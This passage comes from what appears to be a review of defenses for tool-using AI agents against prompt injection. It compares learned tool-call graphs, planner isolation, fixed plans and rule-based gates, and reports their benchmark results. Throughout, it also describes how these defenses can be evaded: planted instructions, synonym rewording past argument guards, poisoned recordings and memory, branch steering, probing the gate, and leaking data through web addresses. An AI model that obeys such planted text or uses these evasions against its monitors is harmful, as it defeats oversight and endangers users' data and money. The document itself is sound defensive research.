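The sample is small, so the error rates are uncertain. At 95% confidence, two misses in 20 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 1% to 32%, and eight false rejections in 80 are consistent with a rate of about 4% to 19%. These ranges assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, but the researchers chose the violations in advance and no attacker adapted to the policy. The test shows that the method can work on two narrow applications. It cannot show that a graph adds much to checks on inputs, because the totals don't separate the violations that the graph caught from those that the input patterns caught.

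### How Praetor builds and enforces its graph

Dang's Praetor builds on the work with system calls and states exactly how much history it keeps. A state consists of a tool and up to w calls that came before it:

s_j = (t_j, (t_{j−w}, …, t_{j−1}))

Here t_j is the tool the agent called at step j, and w is 3 by default. The profiler draws an arrow between two states if one followed the other in a recorded run. Whether the gate allows the next call therefore depends on the last w + 1 calls. If w is at least 1, the two versions of `write_summary` in the support example are separate states.

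Praetor then prunes states with too little data. The paper's rule deletes any state with fewer than three recorded outgoing moves, along with its arrows, and repeats until nothing changes. Taken literally, this rule would erase any workflow without a loop. It would delete the last call, which has no outgoing moves, then the call before it, which no longer has any, and so on back to the start. But the paper also describes terminal states in the finished graph, so the software presumably counts something else, such as visits to a state.

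Each remaining arrow has a guard that checks the call's arguments. A number must lie within the range in the recordings, widened by 5%. A choice from a fixed set must match a recorded choice exactly. For text, a small model converts each recorded value into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The guard stores the average ē of these embeddings and accepts a new text if its distance from ē is at most

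r = max_j D(e_j, ē) + 0.05

where e_j is the embedding of the j-th recorded text and D is the cosine distance, which measures how far two embeddings differ in direction. Operators can require an exact match for sensitive arguments such as file paths.

While the agent runs, the gate keeps a pointer to the current state. When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks that an arrow labeled with the tool's name leaves that state and that the arrow's guard is satisfied. If so, it runs the call and moves the pointer along the arrow. Otherwise it returns an error to the agent, records the attempt in a tamper-evident log and leaves the pointer where it was. The median delay is 2.2 milliseconds per call for an agent with 10 tools and hardly changes for one with 500, because lookup time does not grow with the graph.

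### What Praetor stopped

Dang used 400 benign runs from ToolBench, a public dataset of tool use, for training and 100 for testing. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts at each of five kinds of attack in each workflow. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. PromptArmor uses a language model to filter injected text before the agent acts, and Aegis is a firewall that inspects tool calls one at a time.

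| Defense | All five kinds of attack | Multi-step data theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| PromptArmor | 32.9% | 75.0% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The advantage is largest for multi-step theft, in which each call looks harmless and only the order reveals the attack. A plain list of permitted tools would also have stopped some of these attempts, because they ended in a tool that the agent did not have. These made up 42% of the multi-step attempts in customer service, 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system automation. The other attempts used available tools in an order absent from the recordings.

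Praetor did worse on two agents with more varied work. The attack success rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, about the same as Aegis's rate on the structured workflows. Dang attributes the worse results to the agents' unpredictable behavior, so the graph has to allow more transitions.

A learned graph also combines the runs of many users, so it may allow a sequence that the current user's request does not call for. A graph derived from the user's own request avoids this problem.

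The value of w affects both security and usability. The table shows attack success rates on the structured workflows, first for all attacks and then for "context-sequential" attacks, which make three ordinary calls before a harmful one. The last column gives the benign task failure rate, the share of legitimate tasks that fail because the gate blocks a call they need.

| w | All attacks | Context-sequential attacks | Benign task failure rate |
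|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% | not stated |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | not stated |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | not stated | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | not stated | 7.1% |

Increasing the window w from 3 to 5 lowers the attack success rate by only 0.2 percentage points and more than triples the share of failed tasks. Longer histories divide the same recordings among more states, and pruning the rarer states also blocks legitimate tasks that pass through them. Dang therefore recommends w = 3 for structured workflows. But the context-sequential attacks begin with three ordinary calls, so their 0% success rate at w = 3 may partly reflect the length of the test attacks. A longer series of ordinary calls could push the step that reveals the attack out of the window.

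### When the sequence fits, the arguments decide

Dang also tested splicing by joining 1,000 data-theft sequences to the beginnings of benign runs. Only 14 (1.4%) fitted the customer-service graph, and the argument guards stopped all 14. With so few cases, the true share of fitting sequences that get past the guards could be as high as 23%. The 1.4% is also a poor estimate for an attacker who knows the graph, because such an attacker would choose a sequence that fits.

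Defenders can't realistically rely on keeping the graph secret. Dang simulated an attacker who sent the gate 100 trial calls, saw which ones it allowed, and recovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including those to every high-value tool. Only 1.2% of the attacks that followed succeeded, because the harmful arguments differed too much in meaning from the recorded ones. Once an attacker knows the graph, most of the protection comes from the guards.

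The guards are weaker against rewording. In a test of 500 variants that replaced words with synonyms, 18% got through, because the guards measure similarity of meaning and a synonym hardly changes the embedding. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced the rate to 0.4% when the operator had listed every such argument, but the rate stayed at 18% when the list was incomplete. Exact matching also works much better for file paths than for the body of an email, which differs every time.

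Several of Praetor's published figures sit badly together:

- The customer-service graph has 450 states and 620 arrows, or about 1.4 successors per state, but the paper gives an average of 1.8. The figures would agree if about 106 states had no successor and the average left them out, which the paper does not say.
- The paper reports that 3 of the 142 allowed paths in that graph end in `read_db`. Elsewhere it gives `read_db` as an example of a tool entirely absent from the same agent's vocabulary.
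- It divides 12 wrongly blocked calls into 65% and 35%, which would be 7.8 and 4.2 calls.
- The failure rates of 3.2% and 7.1% cannot come from a single test on 100 runs, where each failure counts for a full percentage point.

None of these reverses the main finding, and averaging over several tests could explain the last one. But they concern the size of the graph, the role of the tool list and the burden on users, which are details a designer would want to copy. Dang offers the code and data on request, so other researchers could check them.

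### Learning from attacks as well as normal work

AgentGuardian and Praetor learn only from normal runs and treat everything else as suspect. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) also uses examples of attacks, so it can learn which unfamiliar calls are dangerous. It compares each proposed action, such as sending an email or making a payment, with labeled runs of both kinds, based on which tools came before and whether each argument came from the user or from untrusted text. A trained classifier then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. The system checks ambiguous actions against a list of argument values from earlier benign runs. If an action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request.

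An alternative version replaces the trained classifier with rules. Eleven hand-written tests look for patterns such as a pair of consecutive actions that never occurred in a benign run. The software then searches for combinations of test results that occurred only in benign runs, only in attacks, or in both. If a new action matches none of these combinations, this version allows it, whereas Praetor blocks anything unfamiliar. Allowing unfamiliar actions interrupts less legitimate work but could let a new kind of attack through.

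For training data, Sequeira and colleagues generated Agent-Sentry Bench, a collection of 5,380 runs in seven settings from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The results depend heavily on how closely the training runs resemble the test runs.

| Version | Training runs | Test runs | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from Agent-Sentry Bench | 96.4% | 96.8% |
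| Classifier | Agent-Sentry Bench | Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Rules | Agent-Sentry Bench | Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Rules | Original tasks | Other runs of the original tasks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Rules | Original tasks | The same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract leads with the last row, in which the system had already seen every run in the test. The second row is closer to a real deployment, where users behave differently from the recordings, and in it the classifier still blocked most attacks but also stopped more than a third of legitimate runs. Users in the original tasks often refer to a file for important details, as in "read the file and pay the bill", so even a legitimate payment takes its account number from untrusted text. Sequeira and colleagues had trained the system mostly on requests that stated such details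 directly.

A monitor can also look only for known attack patterns. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes six stages of an attack on an agent: reconnaissance, building trust, injection, escalation, movement to other systems, and theft of data. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen stages from visible events, would assign each tool call to a stage. Five rules would then examine the last ten calls. One rule would block a network call that carries data from a sensitive read up to five steps earlier, and another would block late-stage changes to configuration files.

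ChainWatch is a design, and nobody has measured how well it works. Narayan and colleagues trace five published attacks through it by hand, using illustrative values for what the software would observe. One trace contradicts the design. In an attack that redirects a victim's WhatsApp messages, the only rule that fires just warns a human reviewer, yet the paper reports a critical alert.

Attacks are hard to recognize by their sequence alone. An attacker who checks an account balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money makes the same four calls as a customer paying a new plumber. An attacker who knew the five-step limit could also insert harmless calls between reading the data and sending it. Narayan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers do not know such settings.

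They say measurements are lacking because no existing benchmark provides labeled recordings of attacks that build up over several calls. Suitable data may already exist. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has published 36,700 recorded runs with labels for attack success, and that STAC, a benchmark of chained tool calls, has published 483 attack chains.

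### Recordings that miss legitimate work

If a legitimate transition occurs in a fraction p of runs, it will be absent from N independent recordings with probability (1 − p)^N. A transition that occurs in 1% of runs has a 55% chance of being absent from the 60 recordings that AgentGuardian used for each application. With 500 recordings, the chance falls to 0.7%.

A complete graph needs every such move at once. Cho and colleagues show that, for a graph with r moves that each occur in at least a share p of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ if

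N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

For a coding agent with 51 moves, a p of 1% and a δ of 5%, this gives 693 recordings. The formula gives no assurance about moves rarer than p. Including more history in each state also makes each move rarer, because it splits the same step among several states.

Pruning further increases the number of recorded runs needed. If Praetor keeps only states observed at least three times, a state that the agent visits once in 1% of runs has about a 24% chance of being left out of a graph built from 400 runs. On the workflows Dang tested, 5,000 recordings reduced the benign task failure rate from 2.0% to 0.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 2.2% to 2.6%.

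More data had the opposite effect on AgentGuardian's input patterns. The pattern for one file-writing tool accepted any text after 10 recordings but was much stricter after 60. With too few examples, the software can't find what legitimate inputs have in common, so it falls back on a pattern that matches everything. An operator who starts with very few recordings may therefore get a graph that blocks too much, along with input patterns that accept anything.

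### Recordings that contain an attack

A gate learned from recorded runs will allow an attack that took place during the recording. A frequency threshold gives limited protection. AgentGuardian adds a transition to its graph after it appears in one run, unless the operator sets a higher minimum. Cho and colleagues drop most transitions that they saw only once. Under Praetor's default threshold, an attacker might need to get the same sequence into only three of 400 runs. A higher threshold would remove more planted sequences, but also more of the rare legitimate ones.

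The argument guards are easier to corrupt. Praetor's numeric ranges extend to the largest recorded value, and the radius of a text guard depends on the most unusual recorded text, so one planted example can widen either.

Dang excludes poisoned recordings from Praetor's guarantees and advises operators to record in an isolated environment with prepared requests. Such recordings are cleaner than those from daily use but less likely to include everything real users do. Forrest and colleagues faced the same choice in 1996 and used artificial messages to record sendmail's behavior. In a follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji recorded normal behavior from both artificial runs and live use.

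Recording runs in an isolated environment may not be enough if the agent keeps its old memory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) shows that instructions stored in an agent's memory can change which tools it chooses, and in what order, during later harmless tasks. The effect can persist over many tasks and return after a correction. A recorded run might therefore show no sign of an attack and still follow an order that an attacker planted weeks earlier. In the paper's tests, a defense that separates memory entries by role reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them. Starting each recording with an empty memory would prevent this, but the graph would then lack any legitimate behavior that depends on memory.

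### When the work changes

Forrest and colleagues did not account for changes in normal behavior over time. This matters sooner for agents, because operators often add tools or revise instructions. Dang simulated such a change by replacing 20% of an agent's tools, and 24.0% of legitimate tasks failed with the old graph.

Praetor updates its graph through human review. When the gate blocks a call, a person can approve it, and the profiler adds the approved sequence at the next scheduled rebuild, for example overnight. In the simulation, approving 350 sequences lowered the failure rate to 3.8%. Dang estimates the review time at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per decision. In those 90 seconds, a reviewer has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is new work or an attack, and a wrong approval permanently adds the attack to the graph.

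Dang suggests that a second language model could summarize blocked calls for the reviewer. But the arguments of a blocked call may contain the attacker's text, so the summarizing model would also need protection from planted instructions.

Agent-Sentry's designers instead expect unfamiliar actions to reach the language model that compares actions with the user's request, and they plan to update the system periodically with new runs. This requires less human work, but a language model then decides the cases where the recordings offer the least guidance.

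A new model can also change an agent's behavior, even when its tools stay the same. Cho and colleagues built one graph from the customer-service runs of four language models and found that it fitted each model's runs perfectly. That is limited evidence that a graph will fit a new model, because this one included runs from all four. Graphs learned from each model separately shared 80% to 92% of their moves. An operator who switches models should record new runs before relying on the old graph to block calls.

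## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

An agent can plan its tool calls from the current request alone, rather than from a graph learned from other users' runs. It does this before it reads any email, web page or file that an attacker could have written. Software outside the model then runs only the planned calls. Text that the agent reads later can change a call's arguments but cannot add a call.

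Planner isolation keeps untrusted text out of the context of the planner, the part of the system that decides which tools to call. It resembles CFI more closely than a learned graph does, because the user's request serves as the source code and the planner as the compiler. The planner is still a language model and may misunderstand the request, but text planted in an email cannot cause the misunderstanding.

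### Two models, only one of which can act

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model is the planner, which reads the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the calls and passes values between the models.

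Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the three latest emails and post the result to the team's channel. In Willison's scheme, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The planner requests `read_inbox(3)`. The controller runs the call and stores the emails in a variable, `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the emails into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
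3. The planner requests `post_message("#team", $VAR2)`. The controller replaces the variable with the text and posts it.

If one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the latest password-reset message, the quarantined model may generate a request to do so, but it has no tool for forwarding mail. The planner never reads the instruction. The agent therefore makes the same two tool calls, `read_inbox` and `post_message`, as it would with harmless mail.

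The attacker can still control the summary. It could contain a false claim or a malicious link, or repeat confidential details from the other two emails in a channel with more readers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "map-reduce" pattern that limits this damage. A separate quarantined model processes each document, so a malicious email can affect only its own summary. Ordinary code can then join the three summaries.

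The planner sometimes needs to know something about the untrusted content. Willison lets it read a quarantined model's answer if software can verify that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories. Longer answers are riskier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely learn about outside software if a quarantined model reduced the documentation to a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, doubts that this is strict enough. An attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which fits the limit and alludes to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

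Willison called the dual-model design "pretty bad" when he proposed it. It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner removes the protection.

### A fixed list of calls

In Willison's scheme the planner can still choose its calls one at a time, as long as it never reads the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "plan-then-execute" pattern in which the model writes the whole list of calls first and may read the results afterwards. They call this a form of control-flow integrity. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has two calls:

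- `calendar.read(today)`
- `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The agent fills in the body of the email after reading the calendar, so someone who plants text in a calendar invitation can rewrite the body but cannot change the recipient or add a third call. A designer can combine a fixed list of calls with a quarantined model, or use either alone.

The planner can also write a program instead of a list. Narisetty and colleagues describe CaMeL, in which a deterministic interpreter combines CFI with labels that record where each value came from and who may receive it. They report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but they took these figures from CaMeL's own paper and did not repeat the test.

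The tools in a fixed list determine how much it restricts an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. Planted text could still make the assistant use these commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Fixing the plan also limits some agents more than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little functionality, because the content of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The plan must be flexible enough for requests such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", where the number of emails is unknown at the start. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of one query and decide whether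 it needs another.

### How IPIGuard builds and follows its plan

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, turn the plan into a graph and allow limited additions to it while the agent works. Their system proceeds in four steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and trusted background information. It writes a tool dependency graph, which has one node for each call and an arrow from one call to another if the second needs the first one's result. The graph has no loops. The planner marks any argument it cannot yet know as `<unknown>` and states its data type.
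2. The system works through the graph so that each call runs only after the calls it depends on. If the planner has already supplied all the arguments, the call can run immediately.
3. If some arguments are unknown, a model reads the earlier results and fills them in. Its instructions are to leave the other arguments unchanged.
4. After a result arrives, the model may request more calls. The system keeps only requests for query tools, which read information, and discards requests for command tools, which change something.

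In one example, a user asks for the address, rating and price of a hotel called City Hub, and for a calendar reminder if the rating is above 4 and the price is below 200. The plan contains three lookups and a calendar entry whose location is still unknown. A planted hotel review contains an instruction to reserve a room at another hotel, but the plan includes no reservation call, so the agent does not make one.

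The published plan for this example leaves out the user's conditions. The graph requires the three lookups to run before the calendar entry is created, but it doesn't require a particular rating or price. Both conditions happened to be met. If the rating had been 3.8, the graph would still have led to the calendar entry, and the model filling in the arguments would have had to detect that the condition wasn't met.

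Another example shows why An and colleagues allow additions to the plan. A user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The planner runs before the agent has the list of channels, so the plan includes a call to read only one. When the list arrives, the model adds calls to read the other three. The list also contains a planted instruction to send Alice a link, but the system would discard any new call to send a message.

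In an allowed-transition graph, this rule adds an arrow from every step to every query tool. An and colleagues consider these additions safe even when an attacker causes them, because reading changes nothing, but reading can still leak data. Willison had warned in 2023 that a request for a web page can carry private data in the web address. An attacker who can make an agent fetch an address of their choice may therefore be able to steal whatever the agent has read. A designer who adopts the rule should treat any tool that contacts an outside server as a command tool. Extra reading also brings more untrusted text into the context from which the model fills in arguments.

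### When the attacker wants a planned call

A fixed plan, like a learned graph, does not by itself stop within-profile attacks, which here use only planned calls. In An and colleagues' banking example, Spotify has raised its price by 10% and the user asks the agent to send the difference for March. The plan is to read the transaction history and then call `send_money`, with the recipient and amount still unknown. The history contains a planted instruction to send as much money as possible to another account.

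IPIGuard uses fake tool calls to keep injected instructions from changing a planned call. Its prompt tells the model to handle any new instructions in tool results with separate calls and leave the planned call unchanged. The system doesn't run those separate calls, but tells the model that they succeeded. In the example, the model proposes a transfer of 1,000,000 to the attacker and is falsely told that it went through. The model then correctly fills in the planned call with Spotify's account and an amount of 5.

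Unlike the restriction on new calls, this defense depends on the model's compliance. It is also designed for text that reads like an instruction. An attacker could instead plant a false fact, such as a notice that Spotify's account number has changed, and the model might copy that number into the planned call because the notice doesn't read like an instruction.

### What IPIGuard stopped

An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, with four standard styles of injection. They ran it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and o4-mini, all now well behind current models. The most detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini. The table covers the most effective injection, which is presented as an important message that the agent must deal with before the user's task.

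| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 68.0% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| Fixed graph only | 52.6% | 42.1% | 3.2% |
| Graph and extra reading | 65.0% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Graph and fake calls | 51.6% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| Full IPIGuard | 69.1% | 57.1% | 0.6% |

The fixed graph alone stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed about 15 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. Extra reading recovered most of that loss, and the fake calls stopped most of the remaining attacks. In another comparison, the paper also reports that the full system completed 67.0% of ordinary tasks. The difference is only two tasks out of 97, so the test is too small to show whether IPIGuard makes the agent complete fewer of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks overall.

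With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate never exceeded 1% across the four injection styles, but it was higher with some other combinations of models. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both planned and carried out the work, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 35% of ordinary tasks. When o4-mini did the planning instead, the agent completed 52% of tasks, and 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Better plans may contain more working calls for an attacker to misuse.

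IPIGuard more than doubled the number of input tokens and nearly doubled the average time per task, from 7.1 to 13.9 seconds. An and colleagues chose the attacks in advance and did not adapt any of them to the defense.

### Carrying protection from one request to the next

Many agents keep information between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice "we discussed yesterday". If the invoice contains an attacker's instructions, a fixed plan keeps Monday's planner from reading them. But Tuesday's planner will read them if it reads the saved invoice to find out what to pay.

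SPA calls the planner once for each request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieving a saved result
- calling a tool
- asking a quarantined model to process text
- showing something to the user
- choosing between two branches
- repeating steps for each item in a collection

The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so a checker can see which values each step uses and check the whole plan before any tool runs. If the check fails or a tool returns an error, the request ends. The planner can't try again, because an attacker might use the errors to steer it towards a harmful plan.

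After a successful run, SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, a security label that records how confidential and trustworthy the value is, and a description. Later planners see only the description, which includes the data format, the purpose of the step and the request that produced it. The earlier planner wrote the purpose before the tool ran, so the contents of the invoice could not have influenced it. On Tuesday, the planner can recognize the Acme invoice from its description and write a payment step that uses the saved account number without reading it.

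The account number may still be the attacker's. SPA can use the labels to block any plan in which untrustworthy data affects a sensitive action, a protection called information-flow control. That would stop a payment to the attacker, but it would also stop a payment to the real Acme if its account number came from the same kind of source.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version that splits each task over several requests. They also tested an "abstract" mode for cases where an attacker controls the tool descriptions. In that mode, the planner invents tools based on the request and writes its plan for them, and the system then looks for installed tools that match.

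| Planner's tools | Flow control | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success rate | AgentDojo-MQ tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Installed | On | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Imaginary | Off | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Imaginary | On | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks. On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in four of 949 attempts against the fixed plan alone. Flow control stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points, mostly because it rejected plans that passed outside information to a sensitive tool. In at least two of the successful attacks behind the 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ, SPA had rejected the plan, so they may be scoring errors.

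These results do not show that flow control is unnecessary, because the injections told the agent to make particular tool calls, which is the kind of attack a fixed plan prevents. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the injections only weakly test attacks that wait in memory. None of the configurations is an ordinary agent with the same model, so it is unclear how many of the attacks would have failed anyway. In the abstract mode, about three quarters of runs ended because the system could not match an imaginary tool to a real one.

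The planner could still use saved values that were hidden from it. When an earlier request had saved a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow control and 89.9% with it. Letting the planner read the saved values raised the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo-MQ only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

### Choosing a workflow that people have reviewed

A planner that writes a new plan for each request can make a new mistake each time. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) instead has the agent choose from a library of approved workflow diagrams. For a request such as "Send a proposal to customer X", the agent finds the matching diagram, fills in the customer's name and starts the run. A workflow engine then follows the diagram, and the agent chooses the next step only where the diagram includes a step for an AI decision.

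The diagram is an allowed-transition graph that people can check before it is used. If the agent can only select a diagram and its inputs, an attacker who misleads it can at worst start the wrong approved workflow or supply the wrong inputs. Those inputs can still do harm, for example by sending the proposal to the attacker. GraphFlow also lets agents draft and edit diagrams. If an agent does this after reading untrusted text, the protection depends on whoever approves the change.

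Morris and colleagues designed GraphFlow for reliability and did not test it against attackers. In a year-long trial at three clinics, an early version completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. They counted a run as complete if it created an order in the clinic's electronic health record system, so the figure does not cover later steps. Most failures came from outside systems, for example when a doctor lacked permission to place an order. The early version also lacked the planned system for proving that workflows meet their specifications. The trial shows that fixed workflows can handle routine clinical work, but a request that fits no approved diagram must wait until someone writes one.

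### Tasks whose steps depend on an email

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Do whatever Dana's email asks." Dana might want a report, a meeting or a payment, and an attacker may have written the email in her name. The planner cannot list the right tool calls without knowing what the email says, but reading it would expose the planner to untrusted text.

An and colleagues choose not to support such tasks. Their example is an agent that reads a to-do list and pays the bills on it. They argue that users should avoid these requests, because once a user tells the agent to act on outside text, a planted instruction looks like part of the task. This limit is reasonable for an agent that handles money, but it also rules out a lot of ordinary work.

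*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of tasks that can't be fully planned in advance. A coding agent that has to fix failing tests cannot know which files to change until it reads the error messages, and each fix may reveal another error. An agent that fetches sales figures may find that the provider has moved the service and the web address in its plan no longer works. If the plan is strictly fixed, the agent can only try the old address again.

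Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or new permissions, so completion rates on AgentDojo probably overstate how well agents with fixed plans would do in less predictable work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects more broadly that plan-then-execute defenses give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Writing the branches in advance

A planner can prepare for several possibilities without reading the email. For Dana's email, the plan could have a quarantined model classify the message as a report request, a meeting request or something else, with a separate set of calls for each answer. This works well when the user has narrowed the task, as in "if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". But the planner cannot predict everything Dana might ask, so any request outside the prepared branches goes unanswered.

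Branches also let the attacker choose which path the agent takes. An email that looks like a meeting request leads to the calendar branch, even if it contains no instruction to the agent. A check against the graph does not detect this because the graph allows every branch, just as CFI accepts either comparison function in the `sort2` example.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on agents that operate websites and other software through the screen. The attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against an agent with separate planning and quarantined models, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent. Separating the models and fixing the plan gave little protection when the attacker only needed to steer the agent into a permitted branch or change a value in a planned action.

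Before the agent reads anything, their own system, COBRA, limits which websites and tools each branch may use and which argument values it may send. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark while keeping 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Effective limits require detailed information about each website. On another benchmark, COBRA initially had only a list of allowed sites, and all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded. It blocked them once it had a description of the operations each site offered.

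COBRA also shows that an agent can complete fewer tasks when it plans without seeing the screen. On 361 computer tasks, an ordinary agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, whereas COBRA completed 38.8% with the same model in both roles. To cover more possibilities, Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans and merge them into one. Of 55 tasks that COBRA had previously solved only after repeated attempts, the merged plans solved 27 on the first attempt. But a plan with more branches gives an attacker more permitted paths, so the limits on each branch become more important.

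### Changing the plan during the task

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans. The agent with the outdated web address could then read the provider's documentation, find the new address and continue. Its permissions would have to change too, since the original plan did not include that address. But an attacker may have written the documentation, so the system needs a way to tell a useful revision from a harmful one.

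It's hard to write a fixed rule for whether a new web address serves the user's task, so Xiang and colleagues would leave the decision to a language model. The model would receive only a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, without the text of the documentation. They criticize existing systems that show tool results directly to the model that updates the plan or permissions, because planted text can mislead that model as well.

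Xiang and colleagues accept that their approach offers no formal guarantee. They aim to stop easy attacks and make the rest harder. Even a structured change can contain something the attacker chose, such as a web address that resembles the provider's. IPIGuard allows new calls only to query tools, so it doesn't have to judge whether a change is safe, but this would not help an agent that needs to add a call that modifies something.

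*ActGuard* (2026) plans only one step ahead. Each time the agent chooses a call, it also predicts which tools it might reasonably use next. Before the next call runs, an audit compares it with that prediction. The prediction is only a reference for the audit, so an unexpected tool is not automatically blocked.

The agent makes each prediction before it sees the result of the current call, so text in that result cannot influence the prediction for the next call, but it can influence the prediction after that. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that first makes a harmful tool seem like a plausible next step and then asks for it one call later. The attack's success would depend on the rest of the audit. A plan written entirely before the agent reads any untrusted text does not have this weakness.

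### Asking the user

The agent could also tell the user what Dana's email asks for and wait for approval. If the user agrees, the approved action becomes a trusted request, and the planner can write a fixed plan for it. Narisetty and colleagues describe user approval as the current answer for tasks in which the agent has to act on untrusted text. But they warn that an attacker can try to deceive the user instead of the agent, and that people who receive many approval requests stop reading them carefully. They say the deepest open problem for this kind of defense is determining which of these tasks can be secured.

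Willison raised the same worry about tired users in 2023, and added that approving every action defeats the purpose of an assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email, since users expect the agent to act and can quickly check a draft on a desktop computer, though checking one through a voice assistant is much harder. Even a careful user might miss stolen data if an attacker used invisible characters to hide it in an email.

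Some questions have to be answered by a person, however good the model is. Xiang and colleagues mention a user who asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails without saying what counts as urgent. They also describe a bug report that tells a coding agent to download and run a script to reproduce the problem. The script may be necessary for the task, or it may steal passwords, and an organization has to decide whether its agents may take that risk.

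They suggest asking such questions at the start of a task where possible, to avoid interruptions later. This works for asking what "urgent" means, but not for questions about an email that the user hasn't read. If the user has read Dana's email, they can say what she wants in the request, for example "Send Dana the March sales report". The planner can then fix the calls without reading the email.

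## Writing rules for tool calls and keeping them current

A policy lists the calls an agent may make instead of fixing them in advance as a plan does, so the agent can still decide what to do next after reading an email or a web page. A rule that forbids call B after call A removes the arrow from A to B in the graph of allowed transitions, even if the policy doesn't define that graph explicitly.

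### What the gate has to guarantee

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, treat the gate as a reference monitor, a component that checks every sensitive operation of a program it does not trust. They credit the idea to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The gate has to meet three requirements:

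- Every call passes through it. A gate placed between the agent and outside servers misses any tool built into the agent itself.
- The agent cannot alter it. A coding agent that can edit the policy file has no effective policy.
- It decides by ordinary code, without consulting a language model. Text that misleads the agent might mislead a second model too.

In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model chooses an action from a finite list of types and fills in its parameters. A checker then computes σ(action, parameters, context), which is either "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity and labels that show how confidential and trustworthy the data is. If the result is "allow", trusted software translates the action into a real tool call.

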